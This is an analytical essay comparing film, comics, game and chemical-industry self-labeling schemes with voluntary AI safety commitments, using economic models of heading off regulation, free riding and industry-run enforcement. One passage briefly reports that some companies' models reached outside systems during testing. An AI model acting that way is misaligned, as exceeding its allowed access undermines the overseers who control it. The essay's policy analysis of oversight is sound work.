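# What entertainment ratings and product self-labeling predict about voluntary AI safety commitments

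## The labeling schemes and the AI promises being compared

In self-regulation, an industry writes its own rules and applies them to itself without a law requiring it to. Newspapers do this when they fund a council to hear complaints about their reporting. A self-labeling regime is a form of self-regulation in which an industry rates, marks or describes its own products for buyers, as with age ratings on video game boxes and stickers on albums with explicit lyrics. In the United States, such regimes go back to Hollywood's rules of the 1930s, and industries usually began them when politicians were threatening to regulate.

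Since 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made a series of voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises that no law required. These companies largely check their own conduct, much as film studios and record companies did, so the older labeling schemes show what can happen after companies make such promises.

The comparison is limited because a label describes a finished product, while many AI promises concern restraint before or during development, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or stopping work if the safeguards are not ready. Outsiders can go to a theatre and find out whether it admits unaccompanied children to an R-rated film, but they cannot find out what a company did during a training run unless the company gives them access.

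### Terms and measures

A rating body assigns the label. It may be independent, funded by the industry, or the producer itself. For American films, it is a board that the Motion Picture Association, the big studios' trade association, runs with theatre owners. A gatekeeper is a business between producer and buyer that can refuse a product that breaks the scheme's rules. For example, a theatre chain may refuse to book unrated films.

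Regulatory threat means a believable prospect that government will impose rules if the industry does not act. In February 1994 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl introduced a bill for a federal commission on video game ratings, and by that autumn the game companies had set up their own rating board. Verification is a check, by someone other than the producer, that a label or promise is true. For example, a laboratory can verify the figure on a refrigerator's label by measuring how much electricity the refrigerator uses. A sanction is a penalty for breaking the rules, such as a fine, expulsion or loss of sales. From 1934 the studios' association threatened its members with a $25,000 fine for releasing a film without the association's seal.

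A scheme's success can be judged by its coverage (how many firms join), compliance (whether those firms do what they said) or outcome (whether the harm falls). These measures can differ widely, as they did for American television. Nearly all the large networks adopted age ratings for their programmes in 1997, and since 2000 federal rules have required every new set with a screen of 13 inches or more to include a V-chip, a circuit that lets parents block programmes by rating, so coverage was close to complete. Yet when the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research charity, surveyed parents in 2004, only 15 percent had ever used the V-chip. More of them glanced at the ratings and decided for themselves, so the labels had some use, but Congress had wanted ratings largely so that parents could block programmes. Neither the coverage nor the survey figure shows whether the networks complied by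 rating each programme honestly.

The distinction matters for AI because a signing ceremony is evidence of coverage and of nothing else.

### The older schemes

The schemes differ a good deal in who does the checking and who can turn a product away.

| Scheme | Who assigns the label | Who checks it | Who can refuse the product | Law in prospect at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film code (1930, with an enforcer from 1934) | Office of the studios' association | The same office, from script to final cut | Theatre chains, many of them studio property | State and city censorship; federal censorship bills |
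| Film ratings (1968) | Board of the studios' association and theatre owners | The same board, with an appeals panel | Theatre chains | State and local age-classification laws |
| Comics code (1954) | Office of the publishers' association | The same office, before printing | Wholesalers and newsstands | State and city bans, after US Senate hearings |
| Television ratings (1997) | Network or producer | Industry monitoring board, mostly on complaint | Local stations in principle; parents through the V-chip | Ratings from a federal advisory committee |
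| Game ratings (1994) | Entertainment Software Rating Board, which the industry funds | The same board, including checks after release | Console makers and shops | Federal ratings commission |
| Music advisory label (1985) | Record company | Nobody outside the company | Shops | Senate hearing in 1985; state labeling bills later |
| Front-of-pack food labels (2000s) | Manufacturer or an industry programme | Food and Drug Administration, for the nutrition figures behind them | Supermarkets | Federal front-of-pack rules |
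| Energy Star (1992) | Manufacturer at first; independent certifiers since 2011 | Laboratories, more strictly since 2011 | Government purchasers and utilities that pay rebates | None specific |
| Chemicals: Responsible Care (US, 1988) | The company, which pledges good conduct | Nobody outside at first; auditors since the 2000s | Nobody in particular; the association can expel a member | Tighter safety law after the 1984 Bhopal gas leak |
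| App privacy labels (Apple, 2020) | App developer | Apple, by spot checks | Apple | None specific; European and Californian privacy laws already applied |

Some rows fit the definitions loosely. Manufacturers choose whether to join Energy Star, but the US Environmental Protection Agency writes the rules. Responsible Care covers a company's behaviour and does not rate products. Music is unusual because some large shops refused to stock albums with the sticker, so a record company could lose sales by labeling honestly.

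Reviewers under the film and comics codes demanded changes to a script or drawn page before the public saw anything, and a publisher who refused could lose the seal and with it most of the market. This makes the codes the closest older parallel to an AI company's promise to hold something back. A modern film rating, by contrast, only describes the film, and the studio can release what it likes under whatever letter the board assigns.

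### What AI developers promised

In July 2023 seven companies made the first large set of promises at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The pledges had no legal force, as the Center for AI Safety explained in *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains eight commitments:

1. to test models, with company staff and outside experts trying to provoke harmful behaviour ("red-teaming"), for biological, chemical, cyber and societal risks, and for the capacity of a model to copy itself;
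2. to share information about dangers and safeguards with other companies and with governments;
3. to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves and disloyal insiders;
4. to reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. to develop watermarks or similar means by which people can recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its safety tests, its limitations and its appropriate uses;
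7. to give priority to research on bias, discrimination and privacy;
8. to build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

Watermarks and model reports are close to traditional labels, since they give users information about something that already exists. Most of the other commitments concern conduct inside the company. None of the eight requires a company to withhold a model, so a developer could test carefully, find something alarming, report it and release the model anyway without breaking any of them.

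The scope is also ambiguous. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the commitment covers nearly every flagship model since then. If the frontier moves, it covers only models that are more powerful than all their rivals on release. Anyone who scores compliance has to choose between these readings. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues took effect, and the White House described them in the same text as a step towards binding obligations, so the threat of regulation was explicit.

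Eight more companies joined that September, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce, as Saenz reported in *White House Secures A.I. Safeguard Agreements From Eight Additional Tech Companies*. The White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) that Apple had also signed.

Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The group was more international than the one behind the White House commitments, with Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. It also included Elon Musk's xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds at which the risks from a model would become intolerable, and to publish its approach before the next summit, in Paris in February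 2025. Each also explicitly promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and nobody outside has the authority to rule that it has crossed one.

Developers carry out this promise through safety frameworks, which state which model capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. Some frameworks are older than the Seoul text. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December. The frameworks work in roughly the same way. The company names a capability, such as giving real help to a person with modest scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model has the capability, the company commits to certain safeguards, such as tighter security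 around the weights or filters on what users may ask, before it releases the model and in some cases before it trains a stronger one. The same company writes the rules, runs the tests, interprets the results and can amend the framework. Since January 2026, a California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Publication is therefore no longer voluntary for them there, but they still largely choose what the framework contains.

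On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six executives signed a further set of commitments at the White House. The document is titled Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, though Trump released it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general. The text is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Trump posted it on Truth Social, and the American Presidency Project at the University of California, Santa Barbara, keeps a copy. The signatories were the chief executives Amodei (Anthropic), Huang (the chip maker Nvidia), Musk (xAI), Pichai (Google) and Zuckerberg (Meta), along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Amazon and Microsoft, both among the original seven companies in 2023, did not sign.

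The commitment has four points, which the Free Press Journal quoted at length in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Each company is to:

- run "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that break into other systems;
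- empower an internal team to make sure that those controls work and that someone fixes whatever goes wrong;
- bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same controls;
- designate an independent committee of its board of directors to receive the reports and see that the company deals with the problems in them.

The concern about models breaking into other systems came from recent cases, disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, in which their models reached outside systems during testing (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A label on the finished product would not have prevented these cases, because they occurred during testing.

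The 2026 commitment is stronger than the Seoul text on verification, because it brings in an outside auditor for the controls themselves, but weaker on restraint, because it contains no threshold and no promise to stop. It is unclear how much the auditor adds. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the signatories never defined who may act as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the commitment's wording supports the objection. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, the six companies already had several of the practices in place before anyone signed, so signing required little change in those areas.

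The commitment sets no penalty for companies that break it. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, and that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. The threat of regulation is also weak. The signatories acknowledged that lawmakers might one day codify the measures, but Trump continued to oppose federal legislation.

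The deadlines followed in December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing and describes the pledges as voluntary. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Without a known penalty, "voluntary" is the better word. The same week, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten general statements on safe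 and human-centred AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. It is unclear how binding the principles are, if at all.

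## Why a company would keep a promise that no law requires

Economists who study self-regulation usually assume that a company spends money to keep a voluntary promise only if it gets something in return. Lenox (2003) argues in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that managers who spend shareholders' money on the public good tend to lose their jobs or lose ground to cheaper rivals. The owners of a private firm, however, may accept lower profits. A company may benefit by heading off a law, improving the whole industry's reputation, or making sales that a gatekeeper would otherwise block. Most of the theory is about heading off laws.

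### Heading off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000) presents a three-stage model in which companies clean up pollution early so that the public will not bother to demand regulation. The paper includes the control of entertainment content among its examples of self-regulation.

1. Firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Call this amount V.
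2. Consumers see V and decide whether to campaign for a law. A campaign has a fixed cost, f, because people have to learn about the problem and find allies, and then a lobbying cost, m. If they campaign, the firms lobby against them, and the outcome is a compulsory cut, C, on top of V.
3. Firms produce and sell their goods. Cleaner production costs more.

Consumers stay out of politics if they are at least as well off with the voluntary cut alone:

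U(V) ≥ U(V + C) − m − f

Here U is how well off consumers are at a given level of pollution control. Because a campaign costs them m + f, they will settle for less than a law would give them. The firms offer the smallest V that keeps consumers from campaigning, if that costs less than fighting the campaign and accepting its result.

The threat of regulation is high when consumers can organise cheaply. If organising is very expensive, consumers will never campaign and firms do nothing. As the cost falls, firms have to offer more to prevent a campaign. But if it falls far enough, satisfying consumers may cost firms more than fighting them, and voluntary action can drop suddenly to zero. Government money for consumer campaigns could therefore backfire.

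The model also assumes that firms cannot reverse their voluntary cuts, because they have built them into their plants, for instance, or sold an environmental group the right to dictate how they log a forest. An AI developer can rewrite its own safety framework, so its commitment is much weaker, and a public that understood this would keep pressing for a law.

Maxwell and colleagues tested their main prediction, that a greater threat of regulation brings more voluntary action, on 17 toxic chemicals that American factories released between 1987 and 1992. The chemicals were unregulated at the time, so legal limits don't explain why total releases fell by 40 percent. The study measured the threat of regulation by the number of Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council members per head in each state, since members care about pollution and have already done much of the work of organising.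 Because pollution might itself affect where environmentalists live, the study used the membership predicted from other facts about each state, such as education and voting. States with higher predicted membership had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped from the industries that polluted most, after allowing for population, income, and land and water area.

This supports the model, but membership reflects more than the threat of a law. Environmentalists also sue companies, oppose their permits and choose what to buy, so pressure from courts and customers could produce the same pattern. The paper also cites a 1986 law that made factories report their releases. The public first saw the figures in June 1989, which made campaigning easier and, according to the model, should have led firms to do more. The timing fits, but there are no figures from before the reporting began for comparison.

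The threat of law cannot be the whole explanation. Lyon (2000) observes in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that governments often sign voluntary environmental agreements with industry when there is no strong threat of regulation. Such agreements may be a weak tool that officials use because a tax has no chance of passing. A signed agreement can therefore mean either that regulation is near or that it is politically out of reach.

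### Eight firms and a possible law

A simple example shows why firms that would all gain from heading off a law may still fail to do it. Suppose an industry has eight firms, and a law would cost each of them 20. The chance of the law is 0.5. If all eight run a voluntary programme, at a cost of 4 each, the chance falls to 0.1. Acting together pays when

(fall in the chance of a law) × (cost of the law) > (cost of the programme)

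If the firms contribute together, each gains 0.4 × 20 = 8 at a cost of 4, so each comes out ahead by 4. But each firm's own contribution cuts the chance of a law by only 0.05, which is worth 0.05 × 20 = 1 to that firm and costs it 4.

| Who joins | Chance of law | Expected cost of law, per firm | Cost of programme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All eight | 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
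| Seven: a member | 0.15 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Seven: the firm outside | 0.15 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The firm that stays out does best by free riding. If every firm reasons the same way, none joins and each expects to lose 10.

A gatekeeper, such as a chain of shops that refuses to stock products from firms outside the programme, can change the result. A firm that joins now gets 1 from the reduced threat plus the value of its sales through the chain, so joining is worthwhile if those sales are worth more than 3, whatever the other seven firms do.

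When the threat of a law is weaker, a voluntary programme may not be worthwhile even if every firm joins. If the chance of a law is only 0.1 to begin with, and a joint programme would cut it to 0.02, each firm gains 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 and pays 4, so the industry does better without the programme. A gatekeeper could still give each firm a reason to join, but only if staying out would lose the firm more than 3.8 in sales, since one firm's contribution to heading off the law is now worth 0.2.

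A voluntary programme can survive free riding. Lenox cites work by Segerson and Dawson showing that some firms will keep a programme going if they fear that it would otherwise collapse. In the example, five firms are enough. Together they cut the chance of a law to 0.25, so each expects to lose 5 to the law and pays 4 for the programme, a total of 9. If one leaves, the other four no longer gain from continuing, and every firm's expected cost returns to 10. Each of the five therefore has a reason to stay, even though three competitors benefit without joining and expect to lose only 5.

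The companies that stay in a voluntary code are likely to be the large ones. An accident at one chemical plant hurts every company the public thinks of as "the chemical industry", and a large company has more to lose. Nash counted about seven environmental codes among the thousands of national trade associations in the United States, and notes in *Industry Codes of Practice* that several come from industries such as chemicals, oil and forestry, which a few very large firms dominate. The public distrusts these industries and tends to judge each one as a whole. Drug companies, which people trust more, had no plans for a code.

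The textile industry, as Nash describes it, is closer to the gatekeeper case. The industry's code was optional, and about a third of the trade association's members took part. Most of the participants sold to clothing companies like The Gap and Levi's, which had codes of conduct of their own.

The effect of having more firms is less clear. More firms means more free riding, but Maxwell and colleagues show that it also changes how hard each side lobbies, so the amount of voluntary action needed to prevent a law may rise or fall. They cite a study by Arora and Cason that found voluntary pollution cuts were more common in industries with many competitors, the opposite of what free riding alone would suggest.

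A lot may depend on whether politicians insist on full membership. If legislators would drop the bill in the example only when all eight firms had joined, each firm's choice would decide the outcome. Staying out would cost it the full 8, so it would join. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) offers some evidence that full membership matters to the people who demand laws. In its experiments on voters, activists and government officials, a voluntary environmental programme reduced the demand for strict regulation most when every company in the industry took part.

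### Cheating, and joining for cover

A firm that has joined still has to decide whether to do what it promised. It will cheat when

(gain from cheating) > (chance of detection) × (sanction)

In the example, cheating saves a company the 4 that the programme costs. But a scheme can take no more from a cheating company than membership is worth to that company. American antitrust law stops a trade association's members from jointly boycotting a competitor or driving up its costs, and a member that dislikes a fine can resign, as Lenox points out.

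Suppose the gatekeeper's sales are worth 3.5. Membership is then worth 4.5, counting the 1 from the reduced threat of law, so the firm joins. It will keep its promise only if the chance of detection times 4.5 is more than 4, which means the scheme has to catch about nine cheats in ten. If the sales are worth 7, membership is worth 8 and the scheme has to catch just over half. Firms are much easier to sign up than to keep honest, so schemes with weak checks normally have high coverage and poor compliance.

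Weak checks also affect who joins. Membership works like insurance because a company that follows its industry's code can tell a court that it was not negligent and its critics that it is doing something. The companies with the worst records have the most use for that protection, and if nobody checks, joining costs them almost nothing. This is adverse selection, and Lenox and King found signs of it among American chemical makers. Once a company has joined, the protection also gives it less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard.

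Lenox sorts firms by whether they join and whether they meet the standard. Leaders join and meet it, laggards join without meeting it, loners meet it without joining, and free riders do neither. Loners sometimes stay out because laggards have made the label embarrassing. Laggards are especially damaging to leaders because buyers cannot tell the two apart. Lenox recommends that the scheme check its members and expel those that fail.

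### When the industry runs the enforcement

The chance of detection in the example is a fixed number. An industry that polices itself can choose it.

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models bodies such as the New York Stock Exchange, to which the American government delegates part of the policing of financial markets. In the model, a broker invests a client's money, and the client cannot see how well the investment does, so a dishonest broker can report a good result as a bad one and keep the difference. The client can deter this by paying a bonus for good results, or can rely on the brokers' association to investigate reports of bad results and fine brokers who lied.

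Investigations protect clients more cheaply than bonuses do. But the association works for the brokers, and if it investigates rarely, clients have to offer large bonuses to keep their brokers honest. So it chooses lax enforcement. It still does some, because with none, some clients would take their money elsewhere. By controlling enforcement, brokers who otherwise compete with each other can charge as if they had a monopoly.

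Suppose the government can also investigate, and decides whether to do so after seeing how often the association investigates. Government investigations cost more, because officials know less about the business, and clients end up paying for them. If nobody else investigated, the government would choose a higher rate of investigation than the association would choose if left alone. Whenever the association stays below the government's rate, the government adds investigations of its own, which drives away clients and cuts the brokers' profits. The association therefore does best by matching the government's rate, and the government then doesn't investigate. In the paper's words, the threat produces "just enough to pre-empt any government enforcement".

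In *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, Van Koten and Ortmann (2014) turned this into a game for 168 participants in a Prague laboratory. In the basic version, a player acting for the association chose to investigate none, 32 percent or 67 percent of bad reports, and then a player acting for the government chose how much investigation to add. At 32 percent, the association earns 17 if the government stays out, but the government player does better by stepping in, which leaves the association with 10. At 67 percent, the government player has no reason to step in, and the association earns 11.

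At first, fewer than half of the pairs usually reached the predicted outcome. By the last of ten rounds, 50 to 60 percent did, compared with the 11 percent expected if players had chosen at random. This looks like only partial support for the model, since nearly half the pairs still missed the outcome in a game where both players could see all the payoffs. Van Koten and Ortmann, however, regard the model's predictions as borne out. Most of the mistakes came from the players acting for the association, who had to work out what the government would do. The government in the laboratory always had the power to act, at a cost known in advance. A real association may face a legislature that takes years to pass anything, and so have much less reason to move from A towards G.

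Private enforcement can also displace other discipline. In a later model from *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), clients can punish a broker by taking their business away after poor results. When the industry starts its own investigations, these can crowd out this punishment and leave clients worse off than before.

### Whether the public would rather have the law

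One objection is that companies head off laws that would cost them more than a voluntary programme, and a law that costs a company more often also does more for the public. Suppose the law in the eight-firm example is worth 100 to the public and the voluntary programme 20. Before the firms act, the public can expect 0.5 × 100 = 50. Afterwards it can expect 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. Each firm has gained 4, but the public's expected benefit has fallen by 22.

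In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, relatively modest programmes reduced demand for tougher rules among voters, activists and officials, which suggests that the danger is real. The researchers describe this effect as a little-studied source of corporate power.

In Maxwell and colleagues' model, the public cannot lose in this way, because consumers campaign whenever that would leave them better off than the voluntary programme. The firms' early efforts do not weaken the consumers' position. Each unit of voluntary cleanup reduces the compulsory part by less than one unit, so a campaign would end with more total cleanup than if the firms had done nothing. If consumers still choose not to campaign, they must be better off under the voluntary programme, and they also save the cost of the campaign. This result depends on a technical condition, that lobbying by one side has only a small effect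 on how well the other side's lobbying works. Maxwell and colleagues also compare the programme with the law that lobbying would produce, which in their model is weaker than the ideal law, and they accept that the voluntary level may be even further from the ideal.

The argument therefore depends on whether the public knows how much firms have done. Consumers in the model know exactly. That is a reasonable assumption for factories that must publish how much they pollute, but a poor one for AI developers that test their own systems and interpret the results.

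Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, examined the objection from the regulator's side. In their model, the regulator can make a law more likely by gathering evidence and persuading legislators, but each further increase in the chance takes more effort than the last. The regulator stops when the extra effort equals the value of what a law would add to the voluntary action already taken. This part of the model fits the objection, because a law adds less if firms have already acted, so the regulator tries less hard and the law becomes less likely.

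But the public can still gain from voluntary action. Take a law worth 100, and suppose that getting it with probability p takes the regulator effort worth 100 × p². With no voluntary action, the regulator chooses p = 0.5, which takes effort of 25, and the expected result is 50 − 25 = 25. If the firms run a programme worth 20, the regulator chooses p = 0.4, which takes effort of 16, and the expected result is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 − 16 = 36. In the eight-firm example the public lost because the chance of a law fell to 0.1, much further than a programme worth 20 could justify. Any chance above 0.375 would have left the public better off, even before counting the effort saved.

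The conclusion changes if the regulator can negotiate a voluntary agreement instead of going to the legislature. The regulator's bargaining power then comes from the chance of a law, and a firm that regulates itself a little in advance can reduce that chance and get a softer agreement. Self-regulation then leaves the public worse off. A firm does this only when the regulator bargains well, because it can get good terms from a weak one anyway. The AI commitments that companies made at the White House look more like negotiated agreements than like steps firms took entirely on their own. Fleckinger and Glachant find that self-regulation makes no difference to the public if the regulator can affect only how strict a law is, not whether one passes.

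*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) models a firm and a regulator who can each act at any moment. The firm regulates itself only if it expects the regulator to act, and the regulator acts only if it expects the firm not to. In the resulting stand-off, the firm acts at an unpredictable time, but on average just soon enough that the regulator is willing to wait. Self-regulation would be cheaper for both, but the delay cancels the regulator's whole saving. Perversely, public regulation becomes more likely when it is more expensive, because the regulator is more patient and the firm can delay longer.

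In Egorov and Harstad's model, the effect of a boycott depends on whether a regulator is active. When no regulator is active, a boycott can lead the company to change its own behavior. Shell, for example, abandoned its plan to sink the Brent Spar oil storage buoy in 1995 after two months of protests, during which sales at its German petrol stations fell by as much as 40 percent. When a regulator is active, a boycott makes public regulation more likely. Egorov and Harstad give the example of Nestlé, which made no credible voluntary change after years of boycotts over infant formula. India's government eventually banned the promotion of formula.

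### What the models predict

If these models are roughly right, the history of labeling schemes should show the following.

- Industries start schemes and tighten them when a law looks likely, and let them slacken when the danger passes. The exception is a law so likely, or so cheap to campaign for, that firms would rather fight it than pre-empt it.
- Where a gatekeeper refuses products that break the rules, most firms join, and they stay after politicians have lost interest. A scheme that has only the threat of law behind it should fade along with the threat.
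- Without outside verification and some record of expelling members, a scheme can have nearly complete coverage and poor compliance, and it will tend to attract the firms that most need its cover. Firms should keep the promises that outsiders can check more reliably than the ones they cannot.
- An industry's own enforcers will look harder when a government body could take over the job, and will do about as much as it takes to keep that body away.
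- A few large firms should find it easier to start a scheme than many small ones, and the largest should join first. The prediction for the total amount of voluntary action is weaker, because the theory points both ways. Full membership is most likely where politicians will accept nothing less.
- Firms keep promises while they are cheap. If the gain from breaking one rises and the chance of detection and the sanction stay the same, compliance should fail at that point, even in a scheme that has worked for years.

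## Film, comics and television codes with and without an enforcer

The history of Hollywood's Production Code comes close to a test of whether a code needs a gatekeeper. The studios adopted the code in 1930 and barely changed its text over the next four years, but they did change who enforced it and how.

### Hollywood's code before 1934

Seven states and more than 100 cities in the United States authorised film censors between 1907 and 1926, according to FIRE, a free-speech organisation. More than 60 percent of the studios' American sales, and nearly all their foreign sales, came from places with official censors, according to Maltby's *The Production Code and the Hays Office*. The studios' trade association hoped to stop censorship from spreading by removing objectionable material first. Its 1927 list of forbidden subjects had little effect. In 1929 producers submitted only 21 percent of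 their scripts for review, according to Piepenburg's *Not Yet Rated* (2018).

The 1930 code was more ambitious. It barred films that would lower the audience's moral standards or win its sympathy for crime, and it set detailed rules on sex, drink and profanity. The enforcement procedure, which the association kept secret, was weak. Studios did not have to submit scripts, and each made its own changes to its finished films. If a studio disagreed with the association's reviewers, a jury of production heads from the member studios decided. The jurors were competitors who might soon want leniency for their own films.

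Cooperation soon became uneven. By October 1930 Fox was ignoring the reviewers' suggestions on at least one film, and Warner Bros. was sending them neither scripts nor finished prints. Maltby finds that studios generally cooperated more when they depended on the smaller theatres that showed films after their big-city openings. Those theatres drew more children and small-town families, the audience that reformers worried about most.

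In September 1931 the association required studios to submit scripts and get approval for finished films. The reviewers could now check every film, but the jury could still overrule them. The Depression had also made the code expensive to follow, because studios short of cash wanted quick returns from the big first-run theatres, where films about sex sold well. In September 1932 the departing chief reviewer counted 111 films in production and warned that 24 of the most prominent dealt with illicit sex. The studio executive Joseph Schenck told Will Hays, the association's president, that producers would sooner abandon the code than obey its spirit, "even at the expense of having censorship in every State in the Union", which the code was supposed to prevent.

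The code had some influence on the studios. Maltby reports that it reduced the cuts ordered by official censors by 30 to 50 percent, and argues that films overall became more cautious between 1930 and 1934. The daring films for which the period is famous number about 25, roughly one percent of Hollywood's releases.

### What changed in 1934

Enforcement began to tighten in March 1933, when the industry was close to bankruptcy and a new president was preparing to regulate business. Hays persuaded the company heads to reaffirm the code and threatened to report defiant producers to the bankers and stockholders. The formal changes came in June 1934, when the association renamed its review office the Production Code Administration, gave it more staff, put Joseph Breen in charge and abolished the producers' jury. A studio could now appeal only to the association's board in New York. Every approved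 film carried a certificate, and the member companies agreed not to release a film without one.

In July the board added the $25,000 fine. Maltby dismisses it as window dressing, because the association never tried to collect it and would probably have broken antitrust law if it had. Exclusion from theatres was a much stronger sanction. The five largest companies owned 70 percent of the first-run theatres in the major cities, and Piepenburg explains that these circuits agreed to show only approved films. Other theatres chose films by their first-run earnings, so a film that the big circuits refused had little chance anywhere.

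The companies had owned most of these theatres throughout the years of patchy compliance, but they did not agree to use them to enforce the code until 1934. They agreed partly because of the Legion of Decency, a Catholic campaign launched that April, whose members pledged to stay away from indecent films. The only sizeable boycott was in Philadelphia, where Warner Bros., the last major studio to resist Breen, owned many theatres. Receipts there fell by 40 percent, according to contemporary reports.

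However, Breen already worked for the association and had spent months planning the campaign with Catholic allies because he needed outside pressure on the producers, so the boycott was not really an outside shock. In March 1934 he drew up a plan for the bishops to threaten boycotts in cities where one of the major companies had large theatre holdings. Federal regulation was also possible, and nearly forty religious and educational organisations had called for it by the end of 1932.

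The change in July 1934 was also less abrupt than the usual account suggests. Four studios were showing "a definite willingness to do the right thing" by March 1934, a month before the Legion's launch. Maltby argues that the industry then exaggerated its reform, as a public act of repentance, to outmanoeuvre the groups that still wanted federal control. Histories that say the code began to work in July 1934 therefore rely partly on the industry's publicity.

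The change lasted, and by 1948 Breen's office was involved in 95 percent of the films made in the United States. Between 1935 and 1945 it rejected only 40 of nearly 6,000 submissions outright, and it later approved 13 of those. Rejections were rare because the office read scripts and negotiated over them before filming, so a studio could drop a scene before paying to shoot it. Most studios also learned not to submit hopeless projects.

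A producer who defied the office could lose its approval. Howard Hughes got approval for *The Outlaw*, then advertised it with pictures of Jane Russell that the association had rejected. The association revoked the film's approval, and in 1946 a federal court refused to intervene.

A strong enforcer also had drawbacks. Independent producers complained that the office treated the five big companies more leniently. Breen used his position to keep out material that might offend powerful people, whether or not the code covered it. He objected to portrayals of villainous senators and dishonest police officers, and once suggested replacing the word "capitalist" in a script with "lunatic".

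### How the film code lost its enforcers

In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Paramount Pictures* that the major studios had conspired to restrain trade in showing films. Over the following decade five of them had to sell their theatres, and the new owners had no duty to uphold the studios' code. In 1952 the court held in *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech covers films, reversing its 1915 ruling. Official censors lost much of their power over the next few years, so the studios had less reason to submit to Breen's office, which had saved them money by keeping out scenes that the censors would cut.

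United Artists released the comedy *The Moon Is Blue* without a seal in 1953, and it did well. *The Man with the Golden Arm* (1955), about heroin addiction, had no seal either, and Frank Sinatra received an Oscar nomination for it. The comedy *Some Like It Hot* (1959) also succeeded without one. United Artists had never owned a theatre chain, so it had less to lose than the five big companies by leaving the system.

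The association responded by loosening the code, first in 1956 and more thoroughly in 1966. The looser code did not keep members in compliance either. In late 1966 MGM, one of the five big companies, released *Blow-Up* without a seal under a subsidiary's name.

The court rulings only partly explain the code's decline. Television was drawing away the family audience, and foreign films were attracting adults with material the code forbade. Even if the studios had kept their theatres, films suitable for everyone might no longer have sold enough tickets.

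### Age ratings and the theatre owners

By the mid-1960s the courts had made it hard to censor films for adults. Decisions in 1957 and 1964 narrowed the legal meaning of obscenity, and *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) required censors to justify a ban and to do so quickly. But in April 1968 the Supreme Court upheld a New York law against selling certain material to minors. On the same day it struck down a Dallas ordinance that classified films for young people, but only because the standards were too vague, so a city with a more precisely worded ordinance could expect to succeed.

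Jack Valenti, who had become the studio association's president in 1966, believed that as many as forty local boards were ready to start classifying films, and a US senator was pressing for a national system. By the autumn of 1968 the industry had its own ratings, which sorted films by age, as the local boards would have done, and left adults free to see what they liked. Valenti also gave social change and the growing independence of directors as reasons for the new system. Piepenburg thinks fear of government mattered most, and the timing supports that, since the old code had been failing for more than a decade before the association replaced it.

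Theatre owners had their own reasons to cooperate. In the cases that reached the Supreme Court, the person at risk was often the exhibitor, who could be jailed or lose a licence for showing a film someone else had made. Owners also depended on local goodwill, and in the 1920s some of their organisations had supported official censorship boards as the best protection for their business. A national rating gave them a defence that required little of them, and their association helped run it. Its president must approve the rating board's head, and theatre representatives sit on the appeals panel. In 1981 the association's members, who ran about 85 percent of American theatres, would not show an unrated film. Undercover ticket purchases later tested whether their staff also turned away children.

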